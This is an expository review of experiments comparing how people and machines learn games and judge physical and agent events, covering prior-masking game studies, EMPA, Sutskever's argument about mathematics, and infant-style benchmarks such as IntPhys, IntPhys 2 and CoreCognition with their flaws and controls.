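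It is reasonable to leave evolution out when comparing how efficiently people and machines learn now. But that comparison doesn't show that the brain has a better method of learning from scratch, because evolution has already given the brain some knowledge at birth.

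## Video-game experiments that take people's prior knowledge away

Several experiments have measured how much people slow down when a redrawn game makes their knowledge of walls, ladders and keys useless.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, first tested how people play without their prior knowledge using a small game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people given no instructions finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key inputs. Forty others played a version whose textures hid what everything was, and took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

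### The altered platform game

In the larger main game, the player has to avoid spikes and a pink enemy, fetch a key and carry it to a door at the top of the screen. Every death restarts the game, and the only reward comes at the door. The researchers recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody took part twice. Players knew that the arrow keys were the controls and that they should finish quickly, but they didn't know the goal. The table gives averages for the original and seven altered versions. The number of distinct game states indicates how widely people had to search.

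| Version | Minutes | Deaths | Distinct states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Meaning hidden: items and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meaning reversed: for example, spikes look like ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Objects masked: plain blocks as above, among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Surfaces masked: empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
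| Similarity masked: as above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Ladders look normal but need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| All these visual clues masked together | 20 | 40 | about 9 times the original |

Turning the whole screen by 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys.

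The players' routes help explain the delays. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but when both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. Players had apparently inferred the goal from the pictures. When empty space looked like platforms, players were slow at first and then sped up, because a texture that had supported them once would support them again. When every platform had its own texture, they stayed slow all the way to the top.

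So many people abandoned the version of the game with everything masked that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. If the 20-minute average covers only those who finished, it probably understates the difficulty.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, so they missed the rewards hidden in the empty space around her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

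### Whether the altered games are just harder to see

Some of the redrawn screens are very cluttered, so people may have slowed down because they could not see the game properly. Dubey and colleagues checked this with a reinforcement-learning agent. Their main game was too hard for it, so they made altered versions of the small game. The agent did about equally well when the researchers masked meaning, objects or surfaces, but it needed nearly twice as many steps when they masked similarity. They attribute this increase to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image and so has a version of the similarity prior built in.

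This check has two weaknesses. The researchers averaged five successful runs, so a change that made the agent fail more often would not show up. The check also shows only that the necessary information was still in the image, not that people could pick it out as easily. The human results answer the objection better, because plain blocks are simpler to look at than the original drawings but still more than doubled the playing time.

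The agent's steady performance is also unsurprising, since it had no knowledge of keys and doors to lose. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) describes an experiment on a system that did have such knowledge. An agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. A model pretrained on images and text picked out promising clips of the agent's play, and the agent learned from those clips more often. On the largest board, the agent's best success rate was 100% with this help and 24% when it reviewed past play at random. The researchers then changed the images only in the clips given to the model, for example by showing keys as lava. The agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often, although its own view of the game had not changed.

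Language models' performance drops less when the clues are words. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports only a mild drop across 35 games when other terms replaced the meaningful names in the rules. Ordinary dictionary words with the wrong meanings did the most harm, and random strings did the least. People showed the same pattern in the platform game, where misleading pictures slowed them more than uninformative ones. Meaningful names help only if they fit the rules. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), the rules can contradict what the names suggest, such as by requiring a small weapon for a large creature, and meaningful names gave models no reliable advantage over nonsense syllables.

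### The ranking of priors and its match with infancy

Dubey and colleagues rank the priors by how much masking each one hurt players' performance. The most important prior is that distinct things are worth investigating, and the second is that things that look alike behave alike. The meanings of items and the uses of surfaces rank next, and knowing how to handle a particular object ranks last.

They compare this ranking with the ages at which children acquire each kind of knowledge. Infants have a basic notion of bounded objects by about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months. They can tell a walkable step from a cliff at about 18 months, and recognise individual objects quickly at 18 to 24 months. The researchers suggest that the earlier a child acquires a prior, the more it matters for solving problems of this kind.

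The playing times don't support the ranking very well, because some versions mask two things at once. Hiding the items' meaning alone added 2.5 minutes to the original game, and masking surfaces alone added 2.9. The decoys were added to a game whose items had already lost their meaning, and they added 3.4 minutes, taking the time from 4.3 minutes to 7.7. Making every platform look different added 2.9 minutes to a game whose surfaces were already masked. These four increases are similar, and the order reverses when they are expressed as multiples. Removing the two supposedly deeper priors made the game 1.8 and 1.6 times as long, compared with 2.4 and 2.6 times for the two shallower ones.

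Even if the ranking is right, its match with the order in which the priors appear in infancy could easily be a coincidence. Meaning and surfaces did not differ reliably in the experiment, and the ages at which they appear in infants overlap. Objects and similarity differed reliably only in how often players died. If importance is judged by playing time, the match is only that the two most important of these four priors are also the two earliest, which would happen by chance one time in six.

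The object prior in the game also differs from the one in Spelke's theory. Her principles are that objects hold together, persist when hidden and act on each other through contact, and none of the redrawn games broke those rules. The researchers masked the assumption that a differently coloured patch is a separate object worth visiting. Young infants may not make that assumption, since three- and five-month-olds treated two touching objects of different colours as one until the objects moved separately.

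The players were adults, who had learned from experience that keys open doors and that the way forward in a platform game is usually up. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of innate and learned knowledge. It shows that this prior knowledge accounts for much of why people learn this game so quickly.

### Atari games

People also learn commercial games quickly. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited 127 people to play one of four Atari games for at least 15 minutes, telling them only which keys to use. In three of the games, players matched a professional tester who had practised for two hours. In all four, players took only a few minutes to beat the score that DDQN, a reinforcement-learning program, reached after 115 hours of play.

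The researchers accept that this comparison is unfair, because DDQN had to learn to see as well as to play. So they also compared how fast people and DDQN improved from the same score.

In one of the games, Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes, collects fish and avoids birds. To test whether knowing about fish and birds helps, the researchers blurred the animals into shapeless blobs for 63 players. These players averaged 417 points in their first game, against 356 for those who saw the normal screen, but the difference was not reliable. Dubey's players, by contrast, took more than twice as long when items lost their meaning. One likely reason is that a key and a door reveal the goal of the platform game, while knowing about real birds is little help with the birds in Frostbite, which can push a person along. The ice, water and igloo also remained recognisable, and scores varied so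 much that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Instruction made a much larger difference. Players who first read the game's manual averaged 1,848 points, and those who watched someone else play for a minute and a half averaged 1,144. Tsividis and colleagues conclude that people quickly build a model of how a game works and that anything that helps them build it speeds up learning.

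### An agent with built-in concepts

The same group then built a program on this principle, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), which they describe in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021). EMPA assumes from the start that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that some chase or avoid others, that events happen only on contact, and that a game ends when the last object of some kind disappears. It has to learn which of these possibilities apply. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 10³⁷ possible games.

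In each cycle, EMPA scores possible sets of rules by how well they predict what has happened so far. It then looks for pairs of objects it has never seen touch, because a collision between them would be the most informative event, and plans a route that brings them together. Once it has learned how to win, it uses the most probable rules to simulate possible moves and choose among them.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each game. Every object appeared as a plain block in a randomly chosen colour, so knowledge of keys and monsters was no help. They measured learning efficiency as

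(levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken).

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps has an efficiency score of 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human figure on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

The learning curves for a game called Bait are typical. The player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA completed all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. DDQN won the first level as quickly as people did, but took 250,000 steps to finish the second and had not finished the third after a million.

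EMPA's results show that built-in concepts of objects, agents and contact are enough for a program to learn games at human-like speed when those concepts fit the games. The fit was almost perfect because EMPA's possible rules came from the same programming language the games were written in. EMPA also received each screen as a list of objects and positions, so it never had to find the objects in an image. The researchers say they don't know how well the approach would work in a world that matches its assumptions less closely.

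The experiment also doesn't show how much the concepts themselves contribute. EMPA failed about as many games as DDQN when the researchers removed the planned exploration or parts of the planning, even though every version kept the division into objects. Good exploration and planning may therefore explain much of the gap between EMPA and DDQN.

Later results suggest that nobody has to write the concepts in by hand. The language models that Botos and colleagues tested got their first wins about as quickly as people did. The researchers also tested EMPA and DDQN on the same games and scored how closely each system matched people, with zero as a perfect match. The closest language model scored 0.28, EMPA 0.49 and DDQN 3.07. The language models matched people less well after they had won a level. People needed a median of 32 steps to win it again, while the language models needed between 45 and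 88, often because smaller models replayed their first winning route with all its detours. Like EMPA, though, the language models received scenes already divided into objects.

### The argument from mathematics and programming

The most important counter-argument is that people also learn well in fields where evolution can't have prepared them. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, made this argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

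Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people powerful priors for seeing, hearing and moving, which mattered to their ancestors for millions of years. He thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, even though small children spend most of their time at home and see little variety. But mathematics and programming are recent, so if people learn those reliably too, he argues, what makes them good learners is "probably not so much a complicated prior, but something more, some fundamental thing". People may have a better method of learning than today's models.

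He is comparing how well people and models learn, not how much they can do, and he agrees that models are already better than the average person at mathematics and coding. He adds that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case people's advantage in learning would come partly from computing power.

The platform-game results give him some support. If people press keys at the same rate as in the small game, about 3,250 a minute, then 20 minutes of play with every visual clue masked comes to roughly 65,000 inputs. The reinforcement-learning agent needed about 4 million for a much easier game. People therefore needed only about a sixtieth as many inputs, even without the priors that the researchers could mask. However, they still knew that things fall, that an arrow key moves a character and that games have goals.

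One reply is that an old prior can help with a new skill. People learn platform games in minutes, even though these games are more recent than programming, but people become about 11 times slower when their assumptions about what they see no longer hold. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe how this could work. They argue that people hold knowledge at several levels, and that general principles, such as an intuitive grasp of physics, narrow down the possible explanations of a new situation. The early systems for number and geometry might help with school mathematics in this way. It is harder to see how they help with algebra or programming, so this reply covers only some of Sutskever's examples.

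Culture is another possible explanation. People invented mathematical notation and programming languages for other people to use, and may have shaped them to suit human minds. Ying and colleagues similarly suggest that the games people find intuitive probably match human biases. People also rarely learn these subjects alone. In *Language and Experience* (2025), Colas, Mills and colleagues had 120 people play grid games, some with written advice from an earlier player or a computer model. The advice sped up learning by steering players away from dangers and towards important discoveries. But language models have also been trained on an enormous amount of human advice, so teaching can't fully explain the difference between people and models.

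It is also doubtful that people learn mathematics quickly in the ordinary sense. At an hour a day, 190 school days a year, a pupil spends nearly 2,300 hours on the subject over 12 years. That is still very little compared with the text a language model trains on, which is the comparison that matters to Sutskever. He calls it "super obvious" that models generalise worse than people, but he doesn't measure how much worse, and he declined to discuss what the better method might be.

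Sutskever's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that concepts of objects, places and agents explain all fast human learning. It doesn't rule out innate advantages, because evolution may have given people a better method of learning that they bring to every task. If he is right, the second step of the argument about benchmarks, that core concepts explain much of people's speed, holds mainly for tasks that resemble the physical world. Equal scores still wouldn't show equal generalisation, since people would still differ from machines in how they learn.

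### Testing machines on newly invented games

To compare methods of learning, researchers need tasks that neither people nor machines have practised. Ying and colleagues, who include Chollet, propose a benchmark that keeps producing "novel games", because any game soon stops being new. The rules, goals or types of object should be hidden at the start and may change during play, so that the player has to experiment to learn how the game works. Designers could change the rules, aims or number of players of an existing game, or combine two games. They give ARC-AGI-3 as an example of a suitable environment.

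Testers would give each player a limited number of attempts and record how quickly it improved. They would also examine how it explored the game and, where possible, what it had learned about the rules. This would show whether a program had won by luck or by repeating a memorised sequence.

The games must also be easy for ordinary people to learn. This gives researchers human scores to compare with machines' scores, but it favours games that suit people's prior knowledge. Redrawn versions of the same games, like those Dubey and colleagues made, would help to distinguish a machine that lacks this knowledge from one that learns slowly.

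Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) made an early attempt at such a supply in *AI GameStore*, using a language model and human testers to make simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the Steam games shop. They gave 106 people two minutes on each of ten games, and tested seven models from 2025 that could read images. The game paused every second while a model chose its next moves. The best model averaged 8.5% of the median human score. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main reason for the low scores, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games.

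The researchers' averaging method makes the typical gap look larger. They raised any score below 1% of the human median to 1% and took the geometric mean, which gives very low scores a lot of weight. A model that got 1% on 35 games and 27% on the other 65 would average 8.5%, although its ordinary mean would be about 18%. The games also fall short of the original proposal, because they copy the main mechanics of popular titles. Some of the people tested had probably played similar games before, and the models may have read about them.

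## Infant tests given to neural networks and multimodal models

A machine that represents objects and agents well can still fail at an unfamiliar game because it plans badly. To test its concepts of objects and agents more directly, researchers have shown machines the kinds of events that psychologists show infants, such as a ball that vanishes behind a screen or a character that takes a pointless detour.

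### From looking time to prediction error

A neural network has no gaze to time, so researchers usually measure its prediction error instead. They give the network the first part of a video, let it predict what comes next, and calculate how far the prediction is from what the video goes on to show. They do this for a possible event and a matching impossible one, then subtract:

surprise score = error on the impossible video − error on the possible video

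A score above zero counts as a correct answer, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the method's assumption that possible videos should be less surprising than impossible ones to a model whose predictions capture real physics.

Machine tests use stricter scoring than infant experiments. Infant experiments test whether a group looks longer at the impossible event on average, while machine tests count how many individual pairs the machine gets right. A machine that is right on 60% of several thousand pairs would pass by the infant standard but look like a near failure in most benchmark tables.

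Looking time and prediction error can both rise for reasons other than impossibility. Infants may look longer at a familiar movement, and a network's error rises with anything hard to predict. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, separated impossibility from these other influences, much as critics of the rotating-screen experiment had done for infants. They animated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case the ball either stopped at the platform's height or kept falling. Stopping was therefore possible on the platform but impossible over the opening.

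Hristov and colleagues gave these videos to V-JEPA 2, one of a family of Meta models that predict an internal summary of the missing parts of a video instead of their pixels. Its average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. The model therefore seemed to detect the impossible event over the opening, but on the platform its error was higher for the possible event. With a single cut-off for "impossible", it classified 80.7% of the videos correctly over the opening and 27.1% on the platform. The error depended on how the ball moved, so a test with only the opening would have made the model look competent.

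A model's prediction error can also come from a part of the picture where nothing impossible happens. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible, then compared the error there with the error over everything the model had predicted. For a small V-JEPA model at an early stage of training on video from cameras worn by infants and young children, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the model was right by its overall error but wrong by its error at the violation. Agreement rose to about 89% by the end of training, so much of the disagreement was due to incomplete training. Another model's score on continuity, though, fell from about 80% to 54% when only the relevant region was counted.

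Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested directly whether V-JEPA 2 retains a hidden object. They showed it a moving ball, then removed the strip of the image that contained the ball's path and had the model fill it in. They compared the result with two versions of the scene, one in which the ball continued and one in which it had disappeared. The prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes at the moment of hiding, and in 0% about a quarter of a second later. The same model scored 84.2% on IntPhys, a benchmark built around hidden objects.

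A faint trace of the ball did remain in the model's prediction, and the model retained the ball for 1.1 seconds when the researchers also hid 90% of the rest of the image, as in its original training. The IntPhys score was a poor measure of whether the model predicted that hidden objects would persist. After a short course of extra training on balls inside boxes, the model predicted the ball when the box opened, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. Extra training without any boxes also raised the score, but the model did not learn to predict the ball.

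### IntPhys, InfLevel and IntPhys 2

IntPhys (2018) tests whether objects persist, keep their shape and follow unbroken paths. Its videos come in sets of four, two possible and two impossible, designed to differ only in the physical event. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (February 2025), Garrido, Ballas and colleagues reported that V-JEPA did very well on IntPhys without being trained for the task. They concluded that predicting video in a learned internal representation is enough to develop an understanding of intuitive physics.

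In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (November 2026) found a flaw in the IntPhys videos. To make an object turn into two behind a screen, the designers had joined the start of one computer-generated video to the end of another. Each video had its own faint visual noise, one or two steps on a brightness scale of 255, and a program can detect the change in noise at the join even though people can't see it.

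Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a detector that finds the first frame where two paired videos differ and labels the one whose still background changes more as impossible. Although the detector contains nothing about objects or motion, it was right on 99.8% of 6,480 pairs. They then repaired the videos by copying pixels so that the noise ran smoothly across the join. V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 69.4%, and their own model's fell from 99.4% to 70.8%, the best score on the repaired set. Chance performance on this many pairs would stay within about one point of 50%, so the models still have some sensitivity to impossible events, though far less than previously reported.

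InfLevel (2022) hides objects for longer and tests continuity, solidity and gravity. The best model reached 80.6% on continuity, but every model was at chance on solidity and gravity. Spelke treats continuity (objects move on unbroken paths) and solidity as parts of a single principle, so if the models have learned something about hidden objects, their knowledge isn't organised the way infants' knowledge is supposed to be.

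*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to IntPhys, with realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. In one set of four videos, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks. In the possible videos, the ball changes course at the bricks and rolls straight on when the path is clear. The impossible videos swap these outcomes. The table combines the 2025 results that Bordes and colleagues list with those from Villar-Corrales and colleagues.

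| Test | Date of result | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys, original videos | February 2025 | V-JEPA | 98.3% |
| IntPhys, original videos | November 2026 | Noise detector with no physics | 99.8% |
| IntPhys, repaired videos | November 2026 | AVJ-WM (best of those tested) | 70.8% |
| InfLevel, continuity | November 2026 | V-JEPA 2.1 | 80.6% |
| InfLevel, solidity and gravity | November 2026 | All models tested | About 50% |
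| IntPhys 2, pairs | Mid-2025 | V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% |
| IntPhys 2, single videos | Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% |
| IntPhys 2, single videos | November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% |
| IntPhys 2, single videos | Mid-2025 | Adults | 96.4% |

The score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Villar-Corrales and colleagues quote from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, is the highest known for a single model judging one video at a time. Google's Gemini-4 Argon scored slightly lower, at 74.6%. Judging single videos is harder than choosing between two, because the model can't cancel out how hard a scene is to predict in general. In about a year and a half, the best multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text, have gone from slightly above chance to more than half of the way to the human score. The specialised video models in the November study remained at chance.

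*GEOPHYS* (2026) reports a higher figure, 93.3% on IntPhys 2 pairs, for a group of video models with complementary strengths. This figure needs careful interpretation because the paper combines models either by majority vote or by a rule it calls "OR". If "OR" credits the group whenever any member is right, it measures how often at least one model is right, and nobody could use it to classify a new video. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal states of individual video models scored between roughly 55% and 68%.

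GPT-6 Astra's score doesn't show how the model reached its answers. The model may represent the hidden ball roughly as an infant does, or it may describe the scene in words and reason that balls don't pass through bricks. The answers to the main set have also been public since 2025. Bordes and colleagues withheld the answers to another 344 videos, and a high score on those would be better evidence.

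### Agents and their goals

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests expectations about agents, and it has the rare advantage that infants and machines took the same test. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed 11-month-olds short silent cartoons over Zoom. Simple shapes without eyes or limbs moved around a grid seen from above. In each task the infant first watched eight videos in which an agent behaved consistently, then one expected and one unexpected outcome. The main experiment included 58 infants, with 47 to 49 in each task.

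The researchers gave the same cartoons to three neural networks. Two predicted the agent's next movement and the third predicted the next video frame. All three had trained on thousands of cartoons that were set in the same grid world and showed only expected behaviour. The researchers measured each network's surprise as its largest error on any single frame.

| Task | Unexpected outcome | Infants | Networks |
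|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Two objects swap places, and the agent goes to the one it had ignored | Looked longer | One expected the agent to return to the same place, two expected neither |
| Two agents | The familiar agent switches object, where in the other outcome a new agent does | No reliable difference | No difference |
| Blocked goal | The agent switches object although it could still reach the old one | No reliable difference | Only the video network was more surprised |
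| Efficient agent | The obstacle has gone, but the agent takes the old detour | Looked longer | More surprised than infants |
| Inefficient agent | An agent that always took needless detours takes another | No reliable difference | No difference |
| Tool | The agent fetches a key it no longer needs | No reliable difference | More surprised, but only if the barrier was absent |

Infants clearly succeeded on two of the six tasks, and both results replicated those of an earlier experiment with 26 infants. The networks passed one of the two and failed the other. Their apparent success with the key was shallow, because they rated the agent's fetching it as unexpected when there was no barrier but not when a barrier was present and out of the way, although the key was equally useless in both cases.

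Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the networks lack principles that infants have. The goal task supports this, although the infants' result in the main experiment was barely statistically significant. The evidence is weaker for their claim that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to become efficient. Infants did not look reliably longer in that task, and the researchers base the claim on the lack of a clear difference between its results and those of the efficient-agent task. They also calculated how closely each network's pattern of surprise matched the infants'. A hypothetical observer equally surprised by everything matched the infants more closely than any of the three networks did, partly because the infants showed little preference in four tasks.

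These were small networks designed to predict agents, so the result is weak evidence about the multimodal models of 2026. It does show how a total score can mislead, since a network that got both the efficient-agent and tool tasks right would have matched the infants' two successes out of six with a different set of expectations.

### Twelve abilities and 230 models

Large multimodal models can answer questions, which lets researchers test them without measuring surprise. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, wrote 1,503 multiple-choice questions about pictures and videos and gave them to 230 models, all from early 2025 or before. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, covers 12 abilities in three groups that follow Piaget's stages of development:

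- Earliest: the boundaries of objects, continuity, permanence, spatial layout, and perceptual constancy (knowing that a thing stays the same when its appearance changes).
- Middle: intuitive physics, seeing from another's viewpoint, conservation of quantity, and categories that contain other categories.
- Latest: understanding intentions, mechanical reasoning and using tools.

People did about equally well on early and late abilities, but the models did much better on the late ones. OpenAI's o1, the best model overall, averaged about 70% on the five earliest abilities and 90% on the three latest, compared with 84% and 87% for people. On permanence, o1 scored 57% and people 88%.

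Calling all this core knowledge stretches the term, because Spelke's systems don't include mechanical reasoning or conservation of quantity. The infant evidence also puts a basic grasp of goals in the first year of life, while CoreCognition places intentions in the last group. Moving intentions to the earliest group would still leave o1 with a gap of about 19 points. A more serious problem is that a question about an early ability can still be hard. In one type of permanence question, a ball is hidden under a cup, several cups are shuffled, and the model has to say where the ball is. A model could answer wrongly because it lost track of the cup, even if it correctly treated the hidden ball as still existing.

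Larger models did better on the late abilities, but size helped much less with seven of the nine early and middle ones. Larger models did worse on viewpoint questions. Li and colleagues suggest that a bias towards the model's own view of the scene grows with size. Models trained to reason step by step had no clear advantage on 10 of the 12 abilities. Li and colleagues conclude that scaling alone can't supply core knowledge, but their data support this only for the models available at the time, which had between 1 billion and 110 billion parameters where the size was public. A trend across those models can't show what other data or training methods would do.

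### Altering the scene so that a shortcut fails

A model can also answer a question about permanence or perspective correctly because it has seen many similar questions. To detect this, Li and colleagues altered the pictures in 45 of their items so that the same question had the opposite answer. They call the method concept hacking.

One item pairs an image of a bridge stretching into the distance with a question about the bridge's width. The far end looks narrower only because of perspective, so the correct answer is that the width stays the same. In the altered version, the bridge actually changes width. A model can answer both versions correctly, only the original, only the altered one, or neither.

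| Ordinary bridge | Altered bridge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same width (right) | Width changes (right) | The model takes account of perspective |
| Same width (right) | Same width (wrong) | It has learned that this kind of question has this answer |
| Width changes (wrong) | Width changes (right) | It takes the picture at face value, which happens to work the second time |
| Width changes (wrong) | Same width (wrong) | It lacks the concept or can't read the picture |

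The first two models would get full marks on an ordinary benchmark. Across all 45 pairs, most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people. Some, including GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered pictures. Others did the reverse. People did equally well on both versions, but almost no models did, and larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones.

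The comparison is a good test for shortcuts, but 45 pairs are too few to measure small differences reliably. A score of 70% on 45 questions has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a model that is equally good at both versions would often appear to do better on one. Scores below chance on only one version are harder to explain by luck.

### Newer results on early visual abilities

The models CoreCognition tested are now several generations old. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) tested newer models on visual tasks that children of six or seven find easy, such as tracking, remembering what they saw and completing partial shapes. The children averaged 95.3 out of 100, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 67.3. Here too, larger models were not reliably better. *BabyVision*, from the same month, compares models with children aged 3 to 12 on abilities that develop before language.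 It describes a pattern like the one Li and colleagues found, in which models do very well on questions that require expertise and badly on simple perception.

GPT-5 is an old model by now. For late 2026, the best evidence besides IntPhys 2 comes from IntPhys-X, another benchmark from Villar-Corrales and colleagues, in which the answer depends on combining sight and sound. A typical item plays the sound of a drumstick hitting something and shows two silent videos, only one of which comes from the same event. The wrong video may show a different number of hits, or one hit at the wrong moment. Gemini-4 Argon averaged 65.3% on tasks of this kind, where guessing gives 50%. People scored about 90% or more on each task.

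The counting task resembles the experiment in which newborns looked longer at the picture that matched the number of sounds they heard. With filmed events, Gemini-4 Argon picked the right video 83% of the time and the right sound 73%. With computer-generated events it scored 56% and 55%, while people scored near 99% throughout. The newborns only had to distinguish 4 from 12, whereas the benchmark includes contrasts such as two hits against three, so these scores don't show that a newborn would beat the model. The model's much lower scores on generated scenes suggest that its ability to match numbers across the senses depends on what the scene looks like.

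On the tests with current scores, the best models perform well above chance but well below adults. The deficit that Li and colleagues found in 2025 has probably shrunk, but the newer tests cover too few of the study's 12 abilities to show whether models still do worse on those that people develop early than on those they develop later.

### Controls from infant and animal research

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and abstraction, argues that AI researchers should test machines with the methods psychologists developed for babies and animals, which, like machines, can't explain themselves. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 conference lecture, sets out Mitchell's advice. The most important rule is to look for other ways the subject could have produced the right answer and design a control for each.

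Clever Hans, a German horse, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but he was reading people's expressions to know when to stop. A commission in 1904 found no trickery, and the horse could perform without his trainer. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

Experiments on whether infants prefer helpful puppets went through a similar process. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top of the hill with the helper's aid, but not when the other character pushed it down. When the group changed which scene included bouncing, infants preferred the character from that scene. When both scenes included it, infants chose each character about half the time. The original team replied that the new version may have obscured what the climber was trying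 to do. The large replication that found no preference came later.

Unintended cues in AI benchmarks can take years to find. The noise detector showed that correct answers on IntPhys can come from such cues, as Pfungst had shown for the horse Clever Hans, but it appeared eight years after the videos. Some controls are easy to run, such as asking the questions without the images. *BabyVision* cites a finding that models could answer 42.9% of the questions in MMMU, an exam-like test about images, this way.

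Mitchell also recommends varying the test items to see whether the system still succeeds, as in the letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. She recommends examining how the system reached its answer as well. Mitchell's group gave o3 and two other reasoning models puzzles built on simple concepts and asked them to state the rule they had used. When the models' answers were right, the stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, one model's rule used the numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the grid. A stated rule is only indirect evidence of what happened inside a model, but the models' rules nearly always matched the grids they produced.

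Controls can raise the estimate of an ability as well as lower it. Estimates of infants' abilities rose when looking-time tests replaced Piaget's search for a hidden toy. Mitchell wants researchers to ask whether a machine fails because of some task demand unrelated to the ability being tested, and to study its wrong answers for clues about the cause.

### Whether the fault lies in seeing or in the question

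Models may fail these tests because they perceive the scene poorly or misunderstand the instructions, rather than because they lack the concept being tested. Several results support this explanation. Li and colleagues tried 11 ways of asking, and most made no difference. But adding a short description of the concept raised accuracy by more than 6%, so the models had some relevant knowledge that they didn't use when asked the plain question. Bordes and colleagues found that changing the question's wording or the number of frames could change a model's score considerably. Models also gave different answers to videos that looked identical to people but differed in details such as drifting clouds.

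A low frame rate alone can sharply lower people's scores. In IntPhys-X, adults judging whether generated sounds and movements coincided were right about 95% of the time at 30 frames a second, but only 68% to 76% of the time at two frames a second. Bordes and colleagues report that in 2025 Google's software passed Gemini models only one frame a second, so they had to stretch their videos to get more frames in. At such low rates, the frames a model receives may not include the moment when a ball passes through a wall.

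Better questions don't always raise scores. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) tested large open multimodal models on IntPhys 2 by letting them answer freely, having them reason step by step, and comparing the probabilities they gave to "yes" and "no", which avoids any trouble with phrasing an answer. The models reached no more than about 52%. Poor visual perception is also an unconvincing explanation for models that answer correctly about an ordinary picture and then give the same answer when the scene has changed.

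Researchers can sometimes tell whether a model's error comes from perception or from a later step. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, the part of V-JEPA 2 that analyses the image represented the ball well when it was visible, but the part that predicts hidden regions left it out. Mitchell's group found the opposite problem when it gave models puzzles as pictures. In some cases the models stated the right rule but failed to apply it because they had misjudged the dimensions of the grid. A benchmark could separate these two kinds of error by first asking what is visible, such as which screen the ball went behind, and then asking where the ball is now. If a model answers the first question correctly and the second wrongly, the error did not come from perception.

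The check works less well for the object concept, the most basic one, because dividing a scene into separate bodies is part of what the object system does. If a model can't separate one object from the next, that perceptual failure is also a failure of the object concept.

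## Machines trained with and without built-in concepts

To find out whether a concept of objects or goals must be built into a machine, researchers train machines with and without it, then compare what they learn and how much data they need. Testing a finished model can show only whether it has the concept.

### The dispute over built-in structure

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and colleagues argue for machines that start with infants' concepts. They call a basic grasp of physics and of other minds "start-up software", because children have it early and use it in later learning. They suggest that the mind runs something like a video game's physics engine, a program that roughly simulates how things fall and collide. One such engine can be used to answer many questions about a tower of blocks, while a network that only recognises patterns may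 need new training for each question. Lake and colleagues also ask about the prospects for "embedding or acquiring" this ability in neural networks, which leaves open the possibility that machines could learn the start-up software.

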